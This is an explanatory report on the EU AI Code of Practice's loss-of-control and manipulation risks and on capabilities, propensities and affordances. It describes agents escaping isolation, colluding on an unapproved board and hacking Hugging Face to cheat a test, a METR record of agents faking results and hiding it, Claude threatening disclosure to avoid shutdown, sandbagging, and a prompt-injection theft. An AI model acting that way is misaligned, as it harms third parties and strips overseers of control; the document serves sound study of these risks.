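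The entry also leaves unclear which humans have to lose the ability. It makes more sense to ask whether anyone who runs the model can still direct and stop it than whether the developer can. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters for download, it can no longer modify or shut down the copies on other people's computers, so every open release would be a loss of control if only the developer counted. The text does not rule out that reading, however.

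### The eight contributing factors

The entry lists eight factors from which the risk "may emerge". The chapter explains only self-reasoning and deception, so the descriptions of the others here follow ordinary usage in AI safety research.

- Misalignment with human intent or values: the model pursues something other than what its users want or what people value. Told to pass a test, it might steal the answers.
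- Self-reasoning: the model can reason about itself and its surroundings, and may be able to tell when someone is testing it.
- Self-replication: the model makes working copies of itself, so that switching off one copy leaves others running.
- Self-improvement: the model increases its own abilities, which can make an earlier assessment out of date.
- Deception: the model systematically produces false beliefs in others, for instance by deliberately doing badly in a test.
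- Resistance to goal modification: the model acts to keep its present aims when its developer tries to change them.
- Power-seeking: the model acquires access, money or computing power beyond what its task requires.
- Autonomous creation or improvement of AI: the model builds or improves AI systems without people directing the work.

None of these factors is a loss of control by itself, and the danger comes mostly from combinations of them. A model that can copy itself but does so only on request poses little danger of this kind, and a badly misaligned model that cannot act outside a chat window is easy to switch off. A provider that finds one factor in its model still has to explain how it could lead to people no longer being able to direct, modify or stop the model.

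### What remains of automated AI research

In November 2024, automated AI research had its own entry, which has since been reduced to the last factor on the list. The final wording covers only models that create or improve AI "autonomously" and no longer mentions speed or unpredictable results.

If a company's model designs and runs thousands of training experiments a week, but engineers study the results before they approve each new model, the factor probably does not apply. The research is much faster, but people still direct it. Whether the factor applies is much less clear if the experiments come so fast that the engineers approve new models without understanding the results. The entry would cover the danger that a flaw in the first model then passes into its successor and the engineers do not know what to correct.

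The AI Office should still learn about such work, because other parts of the chapter cover it. In its report on a new model, a signatory must describe any use of the model in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models, and outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. The chapter also lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk, so signatories have to consider it even if the loss-of-control entry does not apply.

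### How a provider could assess the risk

A signatory must include capabilities in each risk tier it defines for loss of control, and may add propensities, meaning what the model tends to do. For example, a model might reach one tier when it can complete a week of engineering work without help, and a higher one when it can keep a copy of itself running on outside computers. As long as tests show that a model is far from the higher tier, its tendencies matter little. Once the model reaches that tier, the signatory has to rely on evidence about those tendencies and on its own safeguards.

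To study tendencies, testers can put an agent in a simulated situation where breaking a rule would help it finish its task. These tests can miss rare behaviour. If a model disobeys its instructions once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has only about a 10% chance of catching it. If customers then start a million runs, they should expect about 100 cases.

The chapter also mentions using "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have an unwanted trait, such as deceptiveness, to check whether their tests detect it. This helps validate a test, but a trait that researchers have trained into a model may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

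Testing is harder still when a model can recognise a test. If testers suspect that the model is hiding an ability, they can train it further on the task and see whether its score rises. This does not work well for tendencies, because further training can change the tendency they want to measure. Testers can instead inspect the model's written reasoning and internal activity, and under the chapter, providers should give them this access where appropriate. The chapter also notes that training is limited as a safeguard, because teaching a model with examples of bad behaviour can make later instances harder to identify.

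Records of real incidents partly avoid this difficulty. Signatories must take account of serious incidents and of near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but did not. A signatory must also send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The reporting duty covers the whole life of a model, including development. The full risk assessment, by contrast, is required only before a release or after certain changes, so a company may have only lighter tests to rely on when it first runs agents on its own computers.

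### The July 2026 intrusion

OpenAI had placed the agents in what it called "a highly isolated environment", according to Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026). The agents still reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI said they were trying to get the solutions to a cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

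The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates how well AI systems can act without human help, worked with a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. CBS News reported about 1,200 agents, more than 70,000 messages and 700 participants in the attack in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*. OpenAI researchers had given each agent a training or evaluation task. Some tasks were impossible, and the agents used the board to look for ways to cheat.

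More than half of the agents on the board joined in, which makes it hard to call this a rare malfunction. But the agents influenced one another, so they did not make 700 independent decisions. CBS News reports that agents pressed others to accept permanent termination for the good of the "collective", even if their own tasks suffered. Testing one agent at a time would probably miss behaviour that develops only in a group.

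The intrusion supports the first part of the definition because OpenAI wanted the agents isolated and they were not. OpenAI wrote in its own report that this was the first time a group of AI agents was known to have gone on the attack without permission, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The newspaper adds that the agents hacked through several systems over two months without anyone realising. OpenAI lost the ability to direct the agents even though it did not notice that it needed to. A company cannot reliably direct agents whose activity it cannot see, especially when the limits it set for them have already failed.

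The evidence that people lost the other two abilities is much weaker. Showing that they could not shut the agents down would require a failed attempt to do so, and activity that went unnoticed is not evidence of one. Nor does it show that OpenAI could no longer retrain the underlying models. The damage also fell far short of the scale that the Act's definition requires. The incident is best described as a temporary loss of reliable direction, with misalignment as the clearest contributing factor and group behaviour as an aggravating one.

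The agents also gained access to computers inside OpenAI and exposed some of its internal data, a less discussed part of the episode that may matter more. A developer modifies and shuts down its models from its own systems, so agents that controlled those systems could threaten all three abilities at once. CBS News quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who called this breach probably the most alarming event of the episode, partly because no outsider had publicly assessed it.

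METR could not do so because it did not have the data. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI set the terms of the investigation, limited it to the week of the attack on Hugging Face, and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days. OpenAI's own technical report covers the full two months, but in less depth.

The investigators used AI models similar to the ones involved to help analyse the records. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said the agents' own reasoning often swayed the analysis, which he called "very credulous". This matters for companies that want AI to supervise other AI, because a supervisor that accepts the explanations of the agent it is checking adds little protection.

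### The wider record

In May 2026, before the July intrusion, METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder, agents escaped test environments, gave themselves extra access, invented results and tried to cover up what had happened. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had supplied METR with internal models and unpublished information.

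Most of these cases show contributing factors to loss of control. An invented result is evidence of deception, and extra access is a small-scale form of power-seeking, but people don't necessarily lose control of the model in either case. An escape from a test environment comes closer, because the developer's instructions about where the agent may act have failed. The total of 44 also comes without the number of tasks the agents completed. Such incidents would be very rare across a million tasks and common across a thousand, so the report is better evidence that the behaviour occurs at several companies than of how often it occurs.

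After the July disclosure, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also accessed outside networks during internal tests, in what CBS News describes as apparently smaller incidents. Researchers later found another message board that OpenAI's agents had started in May, with roughly 18,000 messages, some about ways to cheat in evaluations. The agents again acted outside their instructions, but discussing cheating does not prevent people from switching them off.

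OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 does not meet the entry's definition of loss of control, because OpenAI still controlled whether the model went on sale. The Code requires signatories to take steps of this kind when they cannot conclude that a model's risks are acceptable, so a shelved model can be a sign that risk management has worked.

### Is the risk still speculative?

The sceptics made their case before any of this happened. In December 2024, CDT called loss of control "fuzzily conceptualised" and doubted that providers could evaluate or mitigate it. It feared that trying would take money and staff away from harms with better evidence. In March 2025, Hugging Face described the risk as close to science fiction. It also distrusted the research that the drafters had cited, arguing that much of it came from companies that profit when their models seem powerful, that it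 treated models too much like people, and that outsiders could not examine the systems involved.

The complaint about sources is weaker now, because Hugging Face's account of the July 2026 attack can't be dismissed as a developer's advertisement. Before OpenAI admitted responsibility, Hugging Face, the victim, had stated publicly that an autonomous agent system drove the attack "end to end". But outsiders still depend on developers for access to the records, as the narrow terms of METR's investigation showed.

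The loss-of-control entry lists misalignment with human intent and does not require a model to seek power or freedom. The agents were misaligned in that sense because they broke into another company to pass a test. Cheating at a badly designed test is a reasonable account of the cause, since the agents pursued a score, some of their tasks were impossible, and better isolation might have prevented the incident.

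The size of the risk depends on whether the behaviour would occur outside OpenAI's tests. If impossible tasks in those tests caused it, developers can largely fix it by changing the tests. If training has given the models a general tendency to ignore limits, it will also occur when customers use them. For this reason, METR wants companies to investigate serious incidents, with independent researchers leading or closely reviewing the work. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to trace the behaviour back to training and ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

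Another objection is that attacks like the one in July may not require the most advanced models, whereas the Act defines a systemic risk as specific to them. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, told Geo News that his firm's agents had achieved similar breaches without the latest models. However, Suiche was describing what agents can do, and the July case was alarming because the agents acted without authorisation. A more capable agent can also do more harm when it disobeys, so a comparison of risk levels would still count the additional danger from the most advanced models.

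Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, goes further. He told CBS News that the hack was "clear evidence" that the world does not know how to build such systems safely, and that more powerful agents would soon follow. His first claim is well supported for isolation and monitoring, which failed at one of the best-resourced companies in the field. Those failures do not imply that agents will soon be impossible to shut down. The sceptics were wrong to treat autonomous misbehaviour as science fiction, but they can still fairly say that nobody has a sound estimate of how likely a large-scale loss of control is.

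The Code requires signatories to assess loss-of-control risk despite that uncertainty. Under the chapter's precautionary principle, they should also consider current trends in model development.

Keeping the assessment up to date is harder. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act assumes a model's risks stay fairly stable after deployment, and that occasional checks are not enough for regulators to oversee agents. The two months at OpenAI support their point, because an assessment made before those agents started work would have been out of date long before anyone knew there was something to report.

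## Why is harmful manipulation on the list, and can it be measured?

AI systems now change people's minds in text chats more than expert humans do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) showed this in experiments with debating champions and professional canvassers. Researchers can therefore measure persuasion, which is one part of harmful manipulation, the fourth risk on the Code's list. They have not measured the harm the Code describes, which is distorting the beliefs and behaviour of whole populations or powerful people.

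### What the entry covers

The European Commission's text on harmful manipulation covers risks from enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The distortion must target large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

The Code's glossary does not define "strategic", but the word normally implies that someone is pursuing a goal. If a chatbot mistakenly gave millions of people the wrong date for an election, it would distort their beliefs, but not strategically. If a party set up the chatbot to mislead its opponents' voters, the distortion would clearly be strategic.

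"Distortion" is harder to define, because persuasion is one of the listed means and most persuasion is harmless. Suppose a health ministry used a model to convince millions of parents, truthfully, that a vaccine was safe. It would deliberately change the beliefs of a large population, yet few people would call that distortion. A distinction drawn in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, would help here. Rational persuasion gives people facts and reasons they can weigh for themselves. Manipulation bypasses their ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts, and it wrongs them even if it fails to change their minds.

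Akbulut and colleagues think that the Code, like the Act's ban on manipulative practices, defines manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. That description fits the ban better than the Code, because the Code's entry on harmful manipulation sets no minimum harm. The entry mentions damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights only as something that manipulative capabilities "could" cause.

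Harmful manipulation is the only entry on the list that refers to democratic processes or fundamental rights. It is also the only one that mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics, such as ethnicity or disability, now that discrimination no longer has its own entry. But the entry doesn't require harm of this kind. It would cover a model that helped someone deceive a central banker about inflation, even if nobody's rights were at stake.

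Recital 110 names disinformation and discrimination but not manipulation. The drafters could still justify listing manipulation by tying it to the capability to persuade.

### Conversation, concealment and targeting

The entry gives special weight to "multi-turn interactions", in which a person and a model exchange several replies. Good evidence supports this emphasis. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments on political opinions with 76,977 adults in the UK. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the gain was 52%. In a conversation, a model can respond to a person's particular doubts.

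The entry also stresses influence that people are unaware of or "cannot reasonably detect", presumably because people who know a speaker's aim can discount what they hear. Labelling messages as AI-generated may not be enough. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) cite research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive. In their own data, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied. The entry's wording is broad enough to cover someone who knows they are talking to a machine but does not know it has been instructed to change their vote.

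The evidence for personalised targeting is weaker. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information about each participant, including their existing opinion and, in some versions, their age, gender and party. This added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect on average, and no method added more than 1 point. Akbulut and colleagues note that other researchers have found larger gains from messages tailored to a person's psychology. The experiments also left out the choice of whom to contact, which is part of what campaigns mean by targeting.

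### One deceptive chatbot under three sets of rules

Suppose a campaign group builds a chatbot on a signatory's model and uses it on a large social network to convince two million people that their votes will not be counted.

The Code applies to the developer of the underlying model, who must assess, before anyone uses the chatbot, how well the model can manipulate people.

Article 5 of the AI Act concerns the chatbot and the people who supply or use it. It bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour, and exploiting certain vulnerable groups, but only where the practice causes or is likely to cause "significant harm". A court would have to decide whether giving up one's vote counts as significant harm. If people believed the lie but voted anyway, the ban would be hard to apply, whereas the Code's entry covers beliefs as well as behaviour. But Article 5 does not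 require that a large population be affected, so a chatbot that pressured one elderly man into handing over his savings could breach it.

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess risks to elections and civic discourse, so the social network would have to deal with the lie whether a person or a machine had written it. These duties would not apply if the same conversations took place in an app below the Act's size threshold.

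The three laws overlap, but none makes the others redundant. Banning a use does not reveal how good a model is at it, and a platform can't find that out before the model's release.

### How persuasive are the models?

In their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

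The human opponents had strong reasons to try hard. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policy positions, received pay for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had a median of about 10,000 career conversations behind them. The AI still won against every group:

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused, compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
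|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers then tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters a tool for practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place, but the debaters did not improve significantly. The AI normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When it had to keep its replies to about 50 words and wait about a minute and a half before sending them, it only tied with the coached debaters. Its lead therefore seems to come mostly from how many claims it can make, and false claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones.

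In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity increased it by 6.6 pence.

These comparisons are fairer than some others. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for example, used a video of 30 to 60 seconds for the human side, while a chat with the AI could last more than eight minutes. An AI's lead could come partly from the extra time. But the 2026 study that used human persuaders instead of a video also had features that suited the AI. Participants and persuaders were strangers, everyone communicated in writing, and the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text. A doctor talking to a patient, or a politician in a room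 full of supporters, might do better.

Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 adults in the UK whether they would sign real petitions. Signing required entering a name and email address on a separate website. A conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. For example, supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to win signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause.

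That result rests on only 15 conditions in one experiment and 8 in the other, so a modest link could have gone undetected. Still, the Code's entry covers both behaviour and beliefs, and a provider that tested only its model's effect on opinions could badly misjudge the model. The finding about sympathisers also suggests that choosing whom to contact may matter more than tailoring the message.

### Measuring manipulation itself

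A model can persuade people without manipulating them, and Akbulut and colleagues tried to separate persuasion from manipulation. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, with tasks on public policy, investment and health supplements. In one condition, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. In another, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

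In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative technique when the researchers asked for them. Without that request, the figure was 8.8%. So the model manipulated to some extent without instructions to do so, though it was still pursuing a goal that the user did not know about. (Another AI model did the counting, after the researchers had checked its judgements against human ones.)

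More manipulation did not reliably mean more influence. In the policy task, both versions of the model changed people's views more than the cards did, but the difference between the two versions was not significant. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success. A provider could count manipulative replies to see how its model behaves, but it would have to test people separately to learn how that behaviour affects them.

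Automated tests are common and cheaper to run. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), for example, includes manipulation among the harmful requests in its evaluations. These tests can show whether a model refuses to help a would-be manipulator, but not whether its help would have worked, because manipulation succeeds only when a person changes their mind or acts.

The results also varied by place and subject. The model was most effective on investment and least effective on health, and participants in India responded differently from those in the UK and US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that evaluators should test models where people will use them. This matters for the EU because their study included no EU country, and the experiments by Hackenburg's teams concerned British issues and causes. Akbulut and colleagues cite other work that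 included Polish voters, but data from one member state is limited evidence about the risk across the EU's 27.

Researchers may not ethically cause participants serious harm, so the study was further limited to fictional investment funds and supplements. It also did not test groups of people, or the use of a model to write material for a propaganda campaign, which is close to the core of what the entry describes.

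### From a paid survey to a whole population

The strongest reason to doubt large-scale harm is that the effects fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the opinion experiments responded. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months after the conversation. The human persuaders' effect had disappeared, as had any measurable effect on donations. The 2025 experiments found slower decay over a shorter period, with 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remaining after a month.

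Reach is the other obstacle. The opinion conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the participants were paid. Suppose a campaign in an election with 10 million voters gets 2% of them to have such a conversation. If 2 in every 100 of them then vote differently, the campaign changes 4,000 votes, or 0.04% of the total. If 20% of voters had the conversation, it would change 0.4%. The assumptions are invented, and a two-point shift on an opinion scale does not translate directly into votes, but the example shows why all three of Hackenburg's teams treat getting people to engage as a major limit.

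An effect that fades within months can still decide a vote held the next day. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics, so a persuader would not always have to build an audience. Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or whether people grow used to them. The harm also depends on who uses AI and what it replaces. If campaigners on both sides use it, much of the effect might cancel out, and a truthful chatbot could leave voters better informed than the leaflets it replaced.

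These experiments provide little evidence about high-stakes decision-makers. Someone trying to manipulate one minister doesn't need to reach many people, and the effect only has to last until the minister signs a document. But ministers have advisers and often know the subject well, and in the 2026 study the AI's lead was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue. Ministers are hard to recruit for studies like these, so this half of the entry is based mostly on reasoning about what could happen.

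### Can a model provider do anything about it?

One objection is that the danger comes from use and distribution, which a model's developer does not control. A paragraph that is harmless in a draft becomes harmful when a network shows it to millions. Hacker and colleagues treat the combination of models with large platforms as a separate level of systemic risk, because recommendation systems and AI can reinforce each other. They also ask why large-scale manipulation should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models.

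The 2025 experiments give that question some weight. Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, became at least as persuasive as GPT-4o when the researchers added a second model that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. Training the small model took about 7.5 × 10^23 operations, less than a tenth of the Act's threshold. The largest developers' safeguards will not stop a manipulator who can do this with a model that runs on a laptop.

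The experiment proves less than it seems to, however, because a version of GPT-4o, a large model, picked the small model's replies at every turn. The advanced models of 2026 have also beaten the best available humans, and nobody has shown that a small model can do so alone.

The best reply to the objection is that developers' choices affect both how persuasive a model is and how honest it is. OpenAI changed the later stages of GPT-4o's training between August 2024 and March 2025. The new version was 3.5 points more persuasive, but the share of its claims rated accurate in fact-checking fell by about 12.5 percentage points. A social network could not have detected or reversed that change, but OpenAI could have tested for it before release. Since audiences apparently can't tell true claims from false ones, accuracy depends largely on the companies that build and deploy the models. In one test,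 telling a model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive, so a developer might be able to make its model more truthful without making it less useful to honest campaigners.

The Code also partly addresses the objection. According to its recitals, the safety chapter applies to models and not to the systems built on them, but providers should consider software into which others may foreseeably integrate the model. A provider could therefore test its model inside a realistic campaign chatbot, but the test would not show how many people would use the chatbot or for how long. Platforms and campaigns hold that information, and after release the provider can monitor only what happens on its own services.

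This makes it awkward to set risk tiers. If a company defined its highest tier as out-persuading trained professionals, the leading models would already have reached it, and the company would need a higher one. If it defined the tier as changing an election result, it could not test models against that tier before release. A more useful tier might require that a model's effect last for months, or grow over repeated conversations, in the EU countries where people will use the model. A company could test for that, although a follow-up of several months would not fit into the weeks before a launch.

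## How do capabilities, propensities and affordances give rise to systemic risk?

A model can cause large-scale harm when it has a dangerous ability, its own tendencies or a user's aims lead it to use that ability, and its tools and access let it act. Appendix 1.3 of the Code groups these factors into capabilities, propensities and affordances, and calls them sources of systemic risk. The same model can therefore pose very different risks depending on how its developer releases it and what others connect it to.

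### The three groups

The glossary in the Future of Life Institute edition defines a source as a factor that "alone or in combination with other factors might give rise to systemic risk". The appendix lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other sources. These lists are open-ended, so a provider cannot ignore a factor just because it is not listed.

Capabilities are what a model can do. Some relate directly to a specified risk, such as the ability to carry out cyber-attacks, help with weapons or manipulate people. Others are useful for almost any purpose, such as planning over long periods, learning new tasks, processing images and sound, and using software tools. Several concern human control, including the ability to evade oversight, self-replicate and automate AI research.

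Propensities are what a model tends to do. They include misalignment with human intent, discriminatory bias, "hallucination", unreliable performance, and collusion or conflict with other AI systems. A model that can write a convincing lie but almost never does so unless a user asks for one has the capability to deceive but only a weak propensity to do so.

Affordances are the conditions that let a model act, such as access to tools, computing power or physical systems. The appendix groups them with other features of a model's release and surroundings, including the number of users, the level of human oversight, how easily someone can remove the safeguards, and the balance between attackers and defenders. For example, a model that finds software flaws is more dangerous if hospitals take months rather than days to install security updates.

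The boundaries between the groups are not always clear. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed the ability to handle text, images and sound as an affordance and scalability as a capability, but the final text swaps them. The grouping can matter because risk tiers have to include capabilities but need not include propensities.

### Why a source is not yet a risk

The December draft notes that capabilities are not risks in themselves and that many of those on the list also have beneficial uses. A hospital's security team, for instance, can use a model that finds software flaws to repair its own systems. The same ability leads to harm only if an attacker can use the model and the flaws have not been fixed.

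A calculation shows how the groups combine. Suppose a company's AI agent performs 100,000 tasks a month. In 1 task out of 1,000, it tries to get into a system it has no permission to use, and 20% of those attempts succeed. The agent would make 100 attempts a month and break in 20 times.

- If the model becomes better at hacking and 80% of attempts succeed, there are 80 break-ins.
- If the company wins ten times as many customers, there are 200, although the model is the same.
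- If further training halves the tendency to try, there are 10.
- If the company takes away the agent's network access, there are none.

The figures are invented, and in practice the factors affect one another. A more capable model might try more often because it has learned that it tends to succeed. Capabilities can also create affordances, as when OpenAI's agents found a way to reach the internet on their own in July 2026.

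Capabilities, propensities and affordances do not matter equally for every specified risk. In deliberate misuse, a person supplies the harmful goal, so the propensities that matter most are how readily the model refuses and how easily a user can overcome its refusals. For loss of control, the model's other tendencies matter much more.

### One model in three settings

Suppose a company trains a model that knows a lot about biology, writes good code and argues persuasively. It refuses most dangerous requests, but it sometimes breaks rules to finish a task. The company could offer it as a chat service, as an agent with tools and internet access, or as parameters that anyone can download. The table compares the likely effects of each option. The Code has no such comparison, so the entries are judgements based on the sources in the appendix.

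| | Chat only | Tools and internet access | Downloadable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sources that change | Starting point | Tool access; less human oversight; contact with other AI systems | Release strategy; removable safeguards; no monitoring by the company |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Advice for people who get past the safeguards | Somewhat higher: the model can run scientific software and search for suppliers | Much higher: users can remove the refusals |
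| Cyber offence | The model writes code, but a person has to run it | Much higher: the model can carry out an attack itself | Higher still: attackers can work without the company seeing them |
| Loss of control | Low: the model cannot act outside the chat | Much higher: rule-breaking can affect real systems | Higher still: the company cannot shut down other people's copies |
| Harmful manipulation | Already substantial, because persuasion needs only a conversation | Higher: the model can research people and contact them | Higher: a campaign can retrain the model and hide its use |

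In the chat setting, the model can affect the world only through its user. If it writes faulty attack code, the user has to notice the fault and report it to the model. With tools, the model can run the code, read the error message and try again hundreds of times. Its ability to plan over long periods, which is of little use in a short chat, also becomes very important.

Tools also expose the model to attacks from third parties. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how attackers used instructions hidden in a website to make Google's Antigravity agent steal its user's login details and code. A model that cannot open websites is not exposed to this attack.

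In both hosted settings, the company can still filter requests, block accounts and withdraw the tools. It loses these options for any copy that someone has downloaded. Suppose 1,000 people want help with a dangerous biology experiment, and the safeguards on the hosted model stop 95% of them, so 50 get help. Once the parameters are public, one skilled person can train the refusals out of the model and share the altered copy. All 1,000 could then get help, even though the model is no more capable in biology than before.

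Publishing the parameters also lowers some risks. Outside researchers can examine the model more closely, which reduces the lack of transparency that the appendix lists as a source of risk. A very large model needs expensive computers, so many people who download it may be unable to run it. But someone else could host it for them, and the company cannot undo the release if it proves to be a mistake.

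The Code reflects this difference by requiring safeguards that suit how a company distributes its model and are sufficiently robust against attempts to remove them. One example it gives is withholding the parameters at first. The duty to protect the parameters against theft ends once they are public.

### What each group demands of testing

Under Measure 3.2, signatories evaluate a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects, depending on the risk. The first three each require a different kind of test.

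Evaluators test a capability by trying to draw out the most the model can do, which the Code calls elicitation. They can give it more time to compute, better instructions, additional tools or further training. One genuine success shows that the model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough, for example if they asked the model only once to find a software flaw.

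A propensity is how often a model tends to do something, so testers need many runs in realistic situations, without pushing the model towards the behaviour. The Code's glossary obscures this by defining elicitation as work to "enhance" both capabilities and propensities. Pushing a model to misbehave shows how bad it could get, which is useful if attackers might push it in the same way, but not how it normally behaves. In the Google DeepMind experiments on manipulation, for example, the replies Gemini gave without an instruction to manipulate are better evidence of its own tendency than the replies it gave with one.

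To account for affordances, testers have to reproduce the conditions in which people will use the model. Appendix 3.2 requires them to match the tools and surrounding software that the provider plans to use or is considering. They must also match the tools and software already used with similar models, if the provider knows about them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model. This second requirement is demanding. A company that intends to sell only a chatbot may know that customers have turned rival models into coding agents. If it also sells access through an interface that would let customers do the same with its model, it cannot reasonably test only the chatbot.

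Other sources in this group are not suited to laboratory tests. A company has to estimate the number of users from sales data, and the balance between attackers and defenders from interviews with security experts or records of past attacks.

### Tendencies that change with the situation

Propensities are hard to measure because some behaviour is rare and some models recognise tests. A tendency may also appear only when the model has the means to act on it.

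Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic gave its Claude model a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness, and access to a fictional company's emails. The emails contained unrelated personal information and showed that the company's leaders planned to shut the model down. Claude reasoned that it could not pursue its goal if it was offline, and threatened to disclose the personal information unless the leaders cancelled the shutdown.

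In a chat window without those emails, the same model would have had nobody to threaten and nothing to threaten them with. A provider therefore cannot measure a model's propensities once and assume the result holds for every product. The experiment also used a deliberately constructed scenario, so it shows that the behaviour can occur but not how often it would in ordinary offices.

The Code has good reason to base risk tiers on capabilities, which are easier to establish than propensities. But a company that considers only capabilities cannot distinguish a reliable agent from an equally capable one that frequently breaks rules. For loss of control, that difference may determine whether the model is safe to release.

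### Sources that lead to no specified risk

Some propensities in the appendix have no obvious counterpart among the four specified risks. Discriminatory bias is the clearest example, since the drafters removed discrimination from the required list but kept bias as a source of risk. Gardhouse and colleagues cite studies in which earlier language models associated Muslims with violence and ranked job applicants differently by gender and race. They worry that if providers attribute such harm to the companies that deploy a model, nobody will examine it when correcting it would be most effective.

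The appendix also lists a propensity for "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties a person in the same position would have, or to other people's legally protected interests. Suppose an agent that manages rented flats unlawfully keeps tenants' deposits because the landlord told it to increase income. If thousands of landlords used the same model, many tenants would lose money. This harm would not fit any of the four specified risks, because the agent has not helped anyone build a weapon, attacked a network or manipulated a population, and the landlords can still switch it off.

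Collusion raises the same problem. Gardhouse and colleagues mention pricing algorithms at German petrol stations that colluded to raise margins. If agents built on general-purpose models did this across many markets, consumers could lose a lot of money, but none of the Code's four specified risks clearly covers higher prices.

Bias and lawlessness can still contribute to a specified risk. For instance, an agent that disregards the law is more likely to break into a computer system, which could be part of a loss of control. They can also point to risks beyond the specified ones. Signatories to the final Code use the list of sources to identify systemic risks, whereas in the December draft they were to use it to analyse risks they had already identified. Since the four specified risks are always included, the list matters most for finding others, so bias and lawlessness belong in it. A provider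 that finds either one must still decide whether the resulting risk is systemic.

### Agents that gain new tools after release

A company can connect an AI agent to new software long after the underlying model went on sale. A travel agency might start with an agent that only searches for flights, then let it read customers' emails, and later give it a company credit card. Each addition lets the same model do more harm when it makes a mistake.

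In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the AI Act deals badly with risks that arise from an agent's affordances. The Act's heaviest duties depend mainly on a model's capabilities or a system's intended use, so when an agent gains new affordances, they argue, the risk increases but the legal duties often do not. They also point out that a model provider cannot fully predict the risks of every combination of tools, permissions and surroundings.

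The criticism applies more to the Act than to the Code. Signatories must update their report on a model and repeat the full risk assessment if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The Code's examples of such grounds include access to additional tools and material changes in how AI systems use the model. A signatory that makes such a change itself must finish the assessment before putting the new version on the market. A company that adds a web browser to its own chatbot therefore cannot rely only on tests run without one.

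The difficulty is greater when someone else adds the tool. If an electricity company connects the model to its control software, the signatory's time for updating the report starts only when the signatory becomes aware of the grounds for an update. It might hear about the connection from the customer or after an incident, or it might never hear about it if the customer downloaded the model. Testing before release doesn't fully solve this, because the duty to match the expected use covers only integrations that the signatory has in mind or knows from similar models. It doesn't cover a company that is the first to try a new kind of integration, so in that case the signatory has to rely on its safety margin.

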